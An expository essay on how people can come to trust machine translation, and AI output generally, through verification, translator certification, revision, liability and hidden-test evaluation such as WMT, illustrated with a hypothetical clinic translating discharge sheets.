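# Machine translation as a model for earning trust in AI output through verification and track record

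## The problem of relying on a translation you cannot read

Machine translation (MT) is the translation of text or speech by a computer system, today usually a large language model or another neural network. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher et al., 2025) cites estimates that MT had more than one billion users in 2021, 99.97% of whom were not professional translators. Many of these people use MT because they cannot read one of the two languages involved, which also keeps them from telling a good translation from a bad one.

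People had to rely on translations they could not read long before computers, and translators and MT researchers have developed ways to manage the problem. Professional bodies examine translators, researchers test systems on texts the developers have not seen, and clients keep records of past work and its faults. Someone who cannot read Finnish can therefore still have decent grounds for trusting a translation into it. People who rely on AI for program code, medical summaries or mathematical proofs are often in the same position, which raises the question of whether these methods would work for them too.

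Which text a user can read depends on the direction of translation. Someone reading a foreign news site in translation cannot read the original. A landlord who sends a translated notice to foreign tenants can read only the original, and the tenants can read only the translation, so none of them can compare the two. Carpuat and colleagues add that a language model may translate as one hidden step in a longer task, in which case the user may not know there is a translation to check.

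### Fluent and wrong

The source text is the text to be translated, and the target text is its translation. Evaluators judge a target text mainly on adequacy, which is whether it keeps the meaning of the source, and fluency, which is whether it reads well in the target language. A target text can be fluent without being adequate. Suppose "Do not stop taking the tablets when you feel better" is translated into a fluent sentence that means "Stop taking the tablets when you feel better". The translation sounds like something a doctor might say, but it tells the patient to do the opposite of what the doctor wrote. A reader who has only the target text has no reason to suspect an error. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that museum visitors who knew no Spanish failed to notice errors in translations from Spanish.

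A critical error is a translation error that could lead a reader to harmful action or a serious false belief. In 2022, WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs shared tests for researchers, used a similar definition that covered misleading changes of meaning that may have consequences for health, safety, legal position, reputation, religion or money. Such a change can come from mistranslating something, leaving it out, or adding something the source never contained, which researchers call hallucination. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples*, the guidelines for professional translators who marked up errors for WMT's 2021 task, includes "Wash your hands" turned into "Shake hands" in a coronavirus warning, and a meeting moved from 8am to 8pm. The guidelines do not count clumsy style as critical, such as "We thanked him with heart" for "We thanked him heartily",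 although it is the fault a lay reader is most likely to notice.

Clumsy wording used to be a more useful warning of mistranslation than it is now. Rule-based systems, the earliest generation, applied dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. Their output was often stilted, and an engineer could trace a wrong word to a particular rule or entry. Statistical systems, which took over from the 1990s, used large collections of existing translations to estimate which phrases corresponded, then joined the phrases, often awkwardly. Neural systems, which Google brought into its public service in 2016, use a trained network to produce the target sentence from the whole source sentence. Large language models are also neural networks, but their developers train them on all kinds of text, and translation is one of their many uses. Neural networks write smoothly whether or not they have the meaning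 right. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan, 2024), which collects mistranslations of Arabic posts about mental health, calls such errors "remarkably *fluent* hallucinations".

Machine translation systems are known to reverse the meaning of some sentences. *It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 translation directions and found that negation could significantly lower translation quality, in some cases by more than 60%. Those systems predate current language models, and the problem has probably shrunk a good deal since. But *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) reports that even advanced systems still produce translations that invert the intent of the source. Its experiments measure how well other programs detect such errors, but don't establish how often current systems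 make them. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know how often it makes these errors on texts like their own.

### A clinic that sends 10,000 sheets a year

A hypothetical clinic sends patients home with a written discharge sheet that covers the diagnosis, what to take and how often, what to avoid, and when to come back. Each year, the staff write 10,000 of these sheets in English for a machine translation system to translate into a language that no one on the staff reads. If one sheet in a thousand contained a critical error, ten patients a year would go home with dangerous instructions, and the staff would not know which patients were affected or that there were any errors.

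The clinic is fictional, but its situation is ordinary. Most emergency departments do not have enough interpreters to translate written discharge instructions in time, according to *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate in Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2025). For *Critical Language Barriers*, Vieira surveyed 2,520 professionals in Britain in 2024, across health, social care, the emergency services, law and the police. A third had used machine translation at work, and most of those users had no training in it. One mental health advocate, quoted in Vieira's *AI Translation in Critical Services*, used Google Translate to tell patients detained under the Mental Health Act about their rights. Despite having used the system, the advocate had no information about how good it was until an interpreter eventually said the text was "almost unintelligible".

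### Verification and track record

Verification means having someone or something able to recognize errors check output against the source or a correct answer. A track record is the checked results of past work, used to predict how well future work will go. People easily forget that the results must be checked. Suppose the clinic has used its system for three years and sent out 30,000 sheets without a complaint. If it has verified none of them, it has no track record. Now suppose a pharmacist who reads both languages compares 200 of the old sheets with their English originals and finds one critical error. The clinic now has a track record, but it covers only those 200 sheets.

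A track record consists of past verifications and the assumption that future work will be like past work. It cannot replace verification where verification is impossible, but it lets the clinic pay for the pharmacist's knowledge once and use it many times. The record is only as reliable as the pharmacist's checks, so it is less reliable if the pharmacist only skimmed the translations.

A few translation errors are discovered by accident, as when a patient comes back ill and the hospital finds that the translated sheet gave the wrong dose. But the hospital doesn't learn of the error if the patient follows a wrong instruction and recovers anyway, or goes to a different hospital. A lack of complaints from 30,000 patients is therefore much weaker evidence of accurate translation than it seems.

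### What a novice can go on

Philosophers have worried about the general form of this problem since Plato, whose *Charmides* asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two rival experts over the other without becoming an expert. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Goldman's novice compares two experts, whereas the clinic may have only one system, but each source of evidence has a counterpart in translation.

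The experts' arguments help a novice least. She usually cannot assess the premises, though she can notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest mastery, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can sound just as polished without knowing the subject. A translation can likewise read fluently without being accurate.

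Agreement is worth something only when the parties are at least partly independent, and Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim in dispute, and let X and Y be the events that two experts each believe it. How far their agreement should move the novice depends on a ratio of probabilities, which splits into two factors:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

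If a second expert is just as likely to follow the first when a claim is false as when it is true, the second opinion leaves the odds of the claim unchanged. The same is true of two MT systems. Suppose one system's output multiplies a novice's odds that a certain reading of a sentence is right by 9. If a fully independent system of the same quality gave the same reading, the total multiplier would be 81. If the second system had the same training data and blind spots as the first, the total could stay close to 9.

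To illustrate bias, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A vendor's published scores for its own translation system deserve similar caution. The value of a credential, such as a pass in a translators' professional examination, depends on the competence of whoever grants it.

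Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence. He acknowledges the objection that a novice doesn't know the right answers, and so can't tell whether an expert was right in the past. He replies that laypeople may be unable to answer a question at one time but able to answer it later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can tell whether a repair succeeded. After enough successes of this kind, a novice can infer that someone has expertise without acquiring it themselves.

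Translation fits this reply awkwardly, because waiting does not usually reveal whether a "not" went missing. The clinic's staff will understand last year's discharge sheets no better in ten years. But a pharmacist who reads both languages well can check within minutes whether "do not stop" survived the translation. Translation's great advantage as a model is that people other than the user, often many of them, have the knowledge needed for the check. The clinic then needs grounds for trusting the pharmacist, so credentials matter again. Goldman allows for that step, since an expert with a verified record can vouch for others.

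### Trust from understanding and trust from behaviour

Goldman wrote about human experts, and Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) take up a similar question about AI models in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. On this account, someone trusts a model if they believe it will keep to a particular "contract" and they stand to lose if it doesn't. The contract has to be explicit, because a system could keep to "the sheets are good on average" while breaking "no sheet reverses an instruction".

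Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a model reaches its output and finding that process sound, as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence of behaviour, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. The clinic cannot really have intrinsic trust. Neural networks are hard even for specialists to interpret, and even a simple, readable model would not help a layperson who has no idea what good reasoning about the task looks like. The clinic must therefore rely on extrinsic trust, which Jacovi and colleagues describe as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. In practice, this means trusting whoever tested the system and how they tested it.

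Trust can also be unwarranted even when it does no harm. Under this definition, trust is warranted only if a change in the model's reliability could change it. Suppose someone replaced the clinic's system with one that writes just as smoothly but drops every tenth "not". If the staff would carry on as before, their trust in the present system is unwarranted, however good that system is.

### Three conditions

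The claim that translation suggests for AI output in general is that a person who cannot judge a piece of work may reasonably rely on it if competent people have verified enough similar work from the same system, and found it good enough for what is at stake. The claim needs three conditions:

1. Somebody competent can check the work.
2. The checked work resembles the work relied on.
3. The system has not changed since the check.

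Jacovi and colleagues set similar requirements for test data. The labels must be correct, the examples must be representative, the process behind the data must not drift much over time, and the metric must measure the contract. The requirement about the metric belongs with competence, because a checker who counts grammar slips but overlooks reversed instructions has not checked what the clinic needs.

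Users can easily overestimate how closely a new translation task resembles those a tool has handled well. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department discharge instructions, which is about as close to the clinic's work as published research comes. At least 90% of sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese, but both tools did less well in Russian. A good record in Spanish would therefore be a poor basis for sending out sheets in Russian. Even at 90% accuracy, a sheet of twenty sentences would contain two inaccurate ones on average, though many inaccuracies are harmless. Quality can also differ between the two directions of a language pair, yet translation services typically present a pair only as supported or not, as Liebling, Robertson and colleagues (2022) observe in *Opportunities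 for Human-centered Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*.

The condition most particular to software is that the system has not changed. A provider can replace the model behind a translation service without changing the interface. Anyone who opens ChatGPT in December 2026 gets a different model from the one Kong and colleagues tested. The newer model is very likely better overall, but it may not be better at negated instructions in the clinic's language. Goldman thinks it plausible that people trained by a proven expert will have comparable expertise. Perhaps a new version from a proven developer deserves some credit on similar grounds, but its quality is still a guess until somebody checks. Distrust can also become outdated. Liebling and colleagues note that professional translators' poor impressions of MT, formed largely on systems from before neural networks, persisted after those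 systems had been replaced.

The clinic starts with none of the three conditions met. Nobody has compared a sheet with its original, and the staff do not know what kinds of text the vendor used in its tests or when the model last changed. Before the clinic can do anything about the system, it has to find someone who can read the sheets and a reason to believe that person reads them well.

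## How human translators come to be trusted

The clinic's staff cannot judge a translated sheet, so they cannot easily judge the person they hire to check one. Economists call a service like this a credence good, which buyers often can't judge even after using it. Shoppers, by contrast, can judge a dress before they buy it and a tin of tuna once they eat it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of credence goods in 1973 in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, where the patient may feel fine afterwards but doesn't know whether the appendix was diseased.

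*The Status of the Translation Profession in the European Union*, a 2012 study for the European Commission by Anthony Pym, François Grin, Claudio Sfreddo and Andy Chan, applies this reasoning to translators. If clients can't tell good translators from bad ones, they have little reason to pay the good ones more, and some of those will find other work. Translators therefore need signals of competence, such as degrees and certificates. A signal is informative only if bad translators find it harder to get than good ones do. Anyone can print "translator" on a business card, so clients learn nothing from it. An examination is more promising, because a bad translator should fail it.

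### How the examinations work

Certification is a formal finding, usually by examination, that a person is competent to translate in a given language direction. The American Translators Association (ATA) offers exams in 16 directions out of English and 15 into English, and someone certified for Spanish into English has to pass a separate exam for English into Spanish. Candidates translate two of three general passages, each 225 to 275 words long, with instructions that explain who the translation is for. ATA's *Online Exam Guidelines* (2025) set a three-hour limit. Candidates may use dictionaries, but ATA's *Guidelines for All Exams* forbid AI and machine translation tools. Candidates must also keep the passages secret, because ATA may reuse them.

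Under the American Translators Association's (ATA) *Grading Procedure*, two graders mark each exam without knowing whose it is, and a third joins them if they disagree. Graders give each error 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points, and a passage fails if its total reaches 18. Candidates must pass both passages. Under ATA's *Framework for Standardized Error Marking* (2023), a mistake in grammar, spelling or punctuation gets at most 4 points, and a grader can take up to 3 points off the total for exceptional translation.

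Phelan (2017), in *Analytical assessment of legal translation*, explains how graders deduct points for errors of meaning. They deduct 8 points for a serious error that leaves the text usable and 16 for one that makes it unusable. A candidate can therefore make a passage unusable with a single error and still pass. A candidate who earns back three points for exceptional translation can even make a further 4-point error and pass, since 16 + 4 − 3 = 17. For example, a candidate who dropped the "not" from "Do not stop taking the tablets" in one of the clinic's sheets could still earn a certificate. This is defensible, because good translators also make mistakes and the exam is meant to judge general ability. But a client shouldn't take the certificate as a promise that there will be no critical errors.

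The same slip would probably fail a candidate in Australia, where the National Accreditation Authority for Translators and Interpreters (NAATI) certifies translators. Its *Certified Translator* test has three tasks, and candidates must pass them all. Two are translations of 250 words each, according to NAATI's *Certification Scheme Design Summary* (2022), and the third is the revision of a flawed translation. At least two examiners independently grade each task on each criterion, from Band 1 (the best) to Band 5. NAATI's *Assessment Rubrics* (2024) require at least Band 2 for conveying meaning, and one distortion or omission that affects the core message is enough to lower the grade to Band 3. The rubrics require only Band 3 for style and register, although NAATI's page about the test lists Band 2 as the minimum for every criterion.

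Courts that examine interpreters, who work with speech, often mark them differently. New Jersey Courts' *How are interpreter tests graded* explains that the test developers choose particular words and phrases in advance, and examiners mark only those, as right or wrong. A rendering counts as wrong only if every examiner agrees that it is. The courts automatically re-grade tests with scores near a threshold, according to New Jersey Courts' *If I think I did better than my score indicates*. The US federal courts' oral exam for Spanish interpreters uses the same kind of marking, with a pass mark of 80%. This method leaves examiners less to disagree about, but a candidate loses no marks for an error in a phrase that the developers didn't choose.

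### What a pass is worth

The ATA's exam has a reputation for difficulty. *Certification Pass Rates 2011-2021* (Koby, 2023) reports that 925 of 4,649 candidates passed in those years, or 19.9%, up from 15.45% in 2004–2014. Rates varied widely by language and direction. Only 4% passed from English into French, compared with 44% from Chinese into English, a newer exam whose early candidates may have included many strong translators who had been waiting for it. The pass rate was 29% from English into Japanese but 11% from Japanese into English. In Canada, 44 of 332 candidates passed the government's interpreter accreditation exam between 2021 and 2025, according to *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026* (Government of Canada, 2026). None of the 21 candidates in November 2024 passed, and 10 of 60 did a year later. A client can't tell from figures like these whether the candidates got better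 or the exam got easier.

A low pass rate sounds reassuring, but it says little about the people who pass. Suppose 30 of every 100 candidates are competent, and the exam passes 60% of those and 3% of the others. About 20 people pass, and 18 of them are competent:

P(competent | pass) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.03) ≈ 0.90

Now suppose the marking is so erratic that the exam passes 25% of the competent candidates and 18% of the others. About 20 people still pass, so the pass rate is unchanged, but the chance that any one of them is competent falls to about 37%.

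Finding out which case is closer to the truth would require checking the later work of people who passed and people who failed, and there is very little evidence of this kind. In 2020, a consultancy that ATA hired to review its certification program, Knapp & Associates, recommended evaluating whether the pass rate reflected the competence of the wider profession. ATA's *The Knapp Review Three Years On* reports that the certification committee declined because it thought this would take unreasonable effort and might be impossible. There was no standardized measure of quality for translators as a whole, and agencies and clients published no data. Certification probably predicts good work to some extent, since the exam is a small sample of the work itself, but how well it does so is unknown.

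There is more evidence on whether examiners agree with one another, and it is mixed. Phelan asked ten experienced translators to use ATA's scheme to mark a student's Spanish translation of part of an English court judgment. Their totals ranged from 9 points to more than 45. Three passed the translation and seven failed it, although six of the ten thought it acceptable for professional purposes. Four assessors gave no points for omissions, and the most anyone gave was 12.

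Those results make ATA's marking look worse than it probably is. Eight of the ten assessors had never used the scheme, and all ten worked alone. The two who were trained ATA graders both failed the translation by a wide margin. Mariana, Cox and Melby (2015), in *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, had nine novices and two experts rate 29 student translations with a scheme based on ATA's grading, and concluded that novices could use it reliably. A bigger concern for the clinic is that both of Phelan's trained graders liked the translation at first. One called it "pretty good" on a quick reading, then found so many errors that she stopped counting. The clinic's pharmacist may be fooled in the same way if she only skims the sheets.

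Simple agreement rates can also make examiners look more consistent than they are. If two examiners each passed 20% of candidates at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), mostly because both would fail most people. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two examiners who agreed on 84% of those candidates would therefore have a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. According to its *Certification Examiners* page, NAATI monitors its examiners with kappa, percentage agreement and Rasch models, which can separate an examiner's severity from the candidates' ability. Researchers have been slower to take up the problem. Eyckmans and Anckaert complain in *Item-based assessment of translation competence* that the literature is full of calls for objectivity but does not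 address reliability.

Agreement has limits as evidence, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who follow one another. ATA chooses its graders from translators who did especially well on its exam. A prospective grader marks a past exam with ATA's tools and then discusses the results with the head of the language group (ATA Chronicle, 2024). This should make the marking more consistent, but it could also pass on any blind spots the existing graders share.

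Certified translators don't have to retake the exam to renew. ATA asks them to remain members and earn 20 continuing education points every three years, according to Kent State University's *How to Become a Certified Translator*. NAATI also requires renewal every three years, through professional development and continued work. The lack of a retest is less of a problem for people than it would be for software, because someone who translated German well in 2020 almost certainly still can. Translators' methods have changed more than their skills. ATA examines them without machine translation, but NAATI (2025) acknowledges that AI has become part of a certified translator's toolkit. A client may therefore hire someone who was certified for unaided work and receive corrected machine output. NAATI's revision task tests a skill close to correcting machine output, but ATA's exam has no such task.

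### Good translators without certificates

Many good translators have no certificate. Some never needed one because their employer or publisher already knows what they can do. Others have no exam to take. A translator from Somali into English, for example, cannot get ATA certification, according to ATA's *Preparing a Translation for Submission to the United States Government*. NAATI offers its Certified Translator test in 36 languages, although its translators and interpreters hold credentials in 180. NAATI fills part of the gap with a lesser credential, Recognised Practising Translator, which it can grant on evidence of recent work, without a certification test. In 2025, translators held 404 of these and 5,315 Certified Translator credentials.

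A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence against a translator. Even in the more favourable of the two imaginary exams above, 12 of the 80 people who failed were competent. But a client choosing among strangers, like the clinic, may believe that excellent uncertified translators exist and still have no way to identify one.

ATA's history gives some reason to doubt the obvious substitutes, degrees and experience. For more than ten years, ATA had an eligibility requirement similar to the minimum education or experience that Knapp proposed. The certification committee concluded that the rule had failed to screen out unprepared candidates or improve the pass rate. Experience may still be worth something, since an entry rule can be too lax to exclude anyone. But the clinic would learn more by paying a translator it already trusts to check a few pages of the newcomer's work against the originals.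 This would be a small exam on texts much closer to the clinic's discharge sheets than ATA's general passages are.

### Certified translations and sworn translators

A certified translation comes with a signed statement that identifies the document, describes the signer's qualifications, and affirms that the translation is complete and accurate. ATA's *What are the basics of a certified translation?* explains that in the United States anyone can sign this statement, even if they are not a certified translator. They may sign for somebody else's translation if they have fully reviewed it. Some offices also ask for a notary, who confirms the signer's identity but does not check the translation.

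*Certification of Accuracy* (2020), a sample statement from the American Translators Association (ATA) for its certified members, affirms the translation's accuracy "to the best of my knowledge, ability, and belief". A translator who misread the source could honestly sign this, so it is poor evidence of accuracy, though it does give the client a named person to hold responsible. Some American offices also ask for a credential. A form from Dakota County, Minnesota, requires translators to declare one, such as ATA accreditation or court certification.

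Much of continental Europe uses sworn translators for official documents. A public authority gives these translators legal status, and their signature and stamp make a translation official. An office that receives a sworn translation of a birth certificate doesn't have to investigate the translator, because the state has already approved them.

How strongly the stamp indicates accuracy depends on how the state chooses its translators. Finland has an Authorized Translator's Examination. Salmi and Kivilehto's *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Assessment* describes it as a test of the professional competence needed for official translations. In France, courts of appeal add translators to their lists of experts after reviewing an application file, without a translation exam. A French sworn translator may be as good as a Finnish one, but the client has less evidence of it. The status is most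 useful when an authority has to accept the document. No official has to accept the clinic's discharge sheets, but patients need them to give the right dose.

### Reputation

Most clients ask other clients whom to hire. A translator's clients can easily tell whether the work arrived on time, what it cost and whether the translator was pleasant to deal with. If they read the target language, they can also judge fluency. They usually can't judge adequacy, so a translator could build an excellent reputation on everything else.

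Legal translators can get very little feedback. Phelan quotes Leo Hickey, who wrote in 2013 that legal translation in Britain had "practically no quality control, no feedback", and that translators seldom saw one another's work. One of Phelan's ten assessors said she would accept the student's translation because she would probably have paid for it and be short of time. If she had doubts, she would ask the translator or agency for clarification, and she might go elsewhere next time. A dissatisfied client like her damages a translator's reputation, but she can judge the translation because she is an experienced translator who can read both texts.

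Some recommendations are therefore much better evidence than others. An agency whose revisers have corrected a translator's work for five years knows a great deal about the translator's errors, and a publisher with bilingual editors may know nearly as much. A hospital that has simply had no complaints knows almost nothing about them, however warmly it recommends the translator. Before relying on a reference, the clinic should ask whether anyone compared the translations with their sources.

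### A second translator

Revision is the correction of a human translation by a second translator. It is the only means a client has of getting direct evidence about the text in hand, because certificates and references concern the translator's past work. A reviser can, for example, find a missing "not" in a medical information sheet before a patient reads it.

ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services published in 2015, makes revision compulsory. After the translator checks their own work, a second person compares the whole translation with the source and corrects it or recommends corrections. This reviser must have a translator's competence and experience in the subject. A further review by someone who reads only the translation is optional. Translators can qualify under the standard with a degree in translation, a degree in another field plus two years of full-time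 experience, or five years of full-time experience. The American Translators Association found credentials of this sort unhelpful as an entry requirement, so the standard relies heavily on the reviser's check.

An agency can display an ISO 17100 certificate after an auditor confirms that the agency follows the required process. The auditor doesn't have to know the languages and doesn't vouch for any particular translation. Agencies also sell work outside the standard, and Phelan notes that some translations never go through revision. A client who wants a second translator should ask whether the price includes one.

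The benefit of revision depends on how many errors the reviser notices. If one in a hundred of the clinic's sheets contained a critical error and the reviser caught four in five of them, one sheet in five hundred would still go out with a critical error. A third reader who was equally good and fully independent would reduce that to one in 2,500. But readers are rarely fully independent. An ambiguous abbreviation can mislead two people in the same way, and a reviser who starts from a smooth draft may accept its interpretation of the source. The omission scores in Phelan's study also suggest that revisers would differ a lot in what they corrected, though some assessors may have noticed the omissions and thought them harmless.

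Revisers can also introduce errors. For example, a reviser who doesn't know a drug name might "correct" it to a more familiar one. NAATI's examiners count the errors a candidate introduces during revision as well as those the candidate leaves in.

### Liability

If a wrong translation causes harm, the client may be able to sue the translator or agency. Many translators carry professional indemnity insurance, which makes a client who wins more likely to be paid. Liability mostly offers recourse after the event, and it can't undo harm such as a patient taking the wrong dose. It is only indirect evidence of accuracy, through its effect on how carefully people work. A translator who could lose money over an error has a reason to look up an unfamiliar term, and an insurer has a reason to charge careless firms more.

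Both effects are weaker for a credence good, because people don't sue over errors they never discover. Suppose a critical error would cost an agency $100,000 if someone traced the harm to the translation, but that happens for only one such error in fifty. The expected cost of each error is then $2,000, and an agency that cared only about money would spend no more than that to prevent one. Liability therefore works best alongside revision or some other check that reveals errors.

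### Which of these a machine can have

Several of these means carry over to machine translation fairly directly. Researchers can test a system on texts its developers haven't seen, much as ATA tests candidates on secret passages, and they can use far more than 500 words. A system can build a record of checked work. A second translator can correct machine output as well as human drafts, and ISO has a separate standard for correcting machine output, ISO 18587. The system can't sign for its own work, but a translator who has fully reviewed its draft could sign for it, although the signature would then rest on the translator's competence.

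Liability is harder to transfer to a translation system, which has no money or professional standing to lose, so a person or company has to bear it. An agency that sells corrected machine output can accept liability by contract, as it would for human work. But the clinic's staff may paste a sheet into a free website, and NAATI warns that free AI tools do not bear the risk for the end user. If the translation is wrong, the clinic will probably be held responsible.

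Human translators can also turn work down. NAATI notes that its practitioners have an ethical obligation to take on work they are qualified for. A translator of tourist brochures who declines a discharge sheet warns the clinic before anyone gets hurt. This protection is imperfect, because translators don't always recognize their limits and some need the money. A typical machine translation service gives no such warning, and will translate the brochure and the discharge sheet with the same apparent confidence. Developers can train a language model to decline or to flag passages it finds doubtful. That would help the clinic only if the model reliably did so on the sheets it would get wrong, and the clinic would need test results to know whether it did.

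## Testing a translation system on hidden texts

A vendor hoping to sell the clinic a translation system will probably offer a demonstration. The vendor might translate three discharge sheets, and a bilingual guest might confirm that all three translations are accurate. The staff would learn little from this if the vendor chose the sheets.

The best-known demonstration of machine translation took place on 7 January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that within five years, perhaps three, machine translation in important fields "may well be an accomplished fact".

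*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a machine with six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, each with at most two English equivalents. The team had chosen more than 60 sentences in advance, mostly about organic chemistry. None was a question or contained a negative, so the demonstration didn't show how the machine would handle a sentence such as "Do not stop taking the tablets".

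Hutchins doesn't regard the chemistry part as a deception, because the program really ran and its rules would have worked on other sentences of the same pattern. But the reporters were more impressed by about 20 sentences on other subjects, and the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for those sentences. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

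The decade that followed was disappointing, so the project's funders set up a committee. Its report, ALPAC (1966), compared some of the 1954 sentences with recent output from four systems that had all translated the same Russian article on space biology. The older sentences were more readable. One of the newer systems, essentially Georgetown's own, had translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". ALPAC called the early results on selected text "deceptively encouraging" and said there was no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific text. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects.

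Hutchins objects that the committee should not have compared a showcase with full-scale systems. That is a fair defence of the later systems, which attempted something much harder. But the comparison still shows how poorly results on chosen sentences can predict results on ordinary text.

### How WMT runs its test

A hidden test set is a collection of texts whose sources or correct answers developers cannot see until their systems are tested. WMT runs the best-known hidden tests of translation each year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs. Research teams and companies entered 36 systems, and the organisers added the other 24, mostly large language models. People judged the translations for about half of the language pairs, and programs scored the rest.

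The procedure has five steps:

1. The organisers collect recent texts by people writing in the source language.
2. They commission reference translations, which are usually professional translations that serve as the standard of comparison.
3. They release the source texts and keep the references back.
4. Entrants run their systems and return the output by a deadline, while the organisers collect output from systems that nobody has entered.
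5. People or programs score the output.

In 2025 the organisers aimed for about 9,000 words of source text in each domain, or kind of text, such as news or social media. Most systems translating from English were therefore tested on about 37,000 words across four domains, compared with about 500 for a candidate in the American Translators Association's exam.

The secrecy is weaker than in that exam, because entrants have the source texts for two weeks before their translations are due. Under this year's timetable, they had them from 18 June to 2 July (WMT, 2026). A dishonest team could use that time to have a translator correct its system's output. The short window and the volume of text make this harder, and entrants must also submit a paper describing how they built their system. Entrants in the category for smaller, open models must release the model itself, so a sceptic can run it and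 check whether it produces similar translations.

### Why the texts must be new

Contamination is the presence of test material in a system's training data, which inflates the system's score. Developers train language models on so much web text that they can easily include a published test without noticing. WMT publishes its sources, references and results after each test, so it can't use the same texts again. Kocmi (2026) confirmed in a message to entrants, *Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites*, that the organisers build a new blind set every year.

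The 2025 test used news articles from February of that year, social media posts from March and April, and an English story that its author had put online in April. Texts this new weren't always available. The Japanese stories dated from 1938 and 1942, although a digital archive had posted them only recently.

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of contamination by contaminating models on purpose. They first searched 325 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data for the texts they planned to use as tests, and found about 10% of the test examples there. They removed those examples from the tests and trained two clean models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training).

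The researchers then resumed training from saved copies of the partly trained models, with examples from WMT's 2023 test mixed in. They did this in 42 ways for each size of model. Some models saw only the source texts, some only the reference translations, and some both. The researchers also varied when the examples appeared and whether the model saw each one 1, 10 or 100 times.

The measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with the reference. When the training data contained sources together with their references, scores rose by as much as 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller. Researchers have often treated a gain of one or two points as progress, so a leak that raises scores this much could easily put a poor system ahead of a good one.

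A model might also improve because the leaked examples are good training material. To check this, Kocyigit and colleagues tested the same models on WMT's 2024 texts, which were not in the training data. Average gains were up to 26 points larger on the leaked test than on the clean one, so in the worst cases most of the apparent improvement came from memorization.

Training on sources alone, or references alone, had small and inconsistent effects on scores. This makes the two-week release of source texts less worrying, and suggests that the old Japanese stories were a serious problem only if Chinese translations of them were also online. But storing sources and references in separate files gives only partial protection, because models trained on both in different places still gained more than models trained only on the references. Scores were also inflated more for translation out of English,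 the direction the clinic needs.

The experiment is a limited guide to current systems because Kocyigit and colleagues trained each model from a single starting point, and today's leading models are far larger than 8 billion parameters. Contamination had a bigger effect on the larger model, but they warn that this trend may not continue. Nobody can use their figures to correct a vendor's score, but the clinic can disregard a high score on WMT's 2023 texts from a model trained in 2026 unless the vendor can show that the training data excluded those texts.

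### Original texts, whole documents and difficult ones

Kocmi and colleagues used only texts originally written in the source language, because translated texts can make the test too easy. Translators often produce simpler, more literal prose than people writing from scratch, a style researchers call translationese. A Finnish article translated from English, for example, would probably follow English sentence structure in places, making it easier to translate into English than an article by a Finnish journalist. The English original might also be in the system's training data.

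The organisers also gave entrants whole documents, or the opening section of some long ones. A discharge sheet might say "Keep the dressing dry. Change it every two days." In a language with grammatical gender, the right word for "it" depends on the word used for "dressing", so the system needs the first sentence to translate the second, and a judge needs it to check the translation. The organisers asked language models to translate each document in one go and keep its paragraph breaks. GPT-4.1 did this for 97% of the material, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 27%, and the organisers had to give it most of the texts one paragraph at a time.

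A test can also be too easy to separate good systems from excellent ones, because scores bunch together when every system translates nearly everything correctly. To prevent this, Kocmi and colleagues used difficulty sampling for news, speech and social media. A program estimated how well systems were likely to translate each source text, and the organisers kept the texts with the lowest estimates. They then read these and removed any that were just garbled. For speech, the sampling removed 90% of the clips. For English news, the organisers used only opinion pieces, which tend to be more complex in style than ordinary reporting.

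Difficulty sampling makes the scores harder for prospective users to interpret, because a system's error rate on unusually hard texts differs from its error rate on ordinary ones. The program can also detect only the kinds of difficulty it has learned. It would probably rate "Do not stop taking the tablets when you feel better" as easy because the sentence is short and plain, although a mistranslation could be dangerous.

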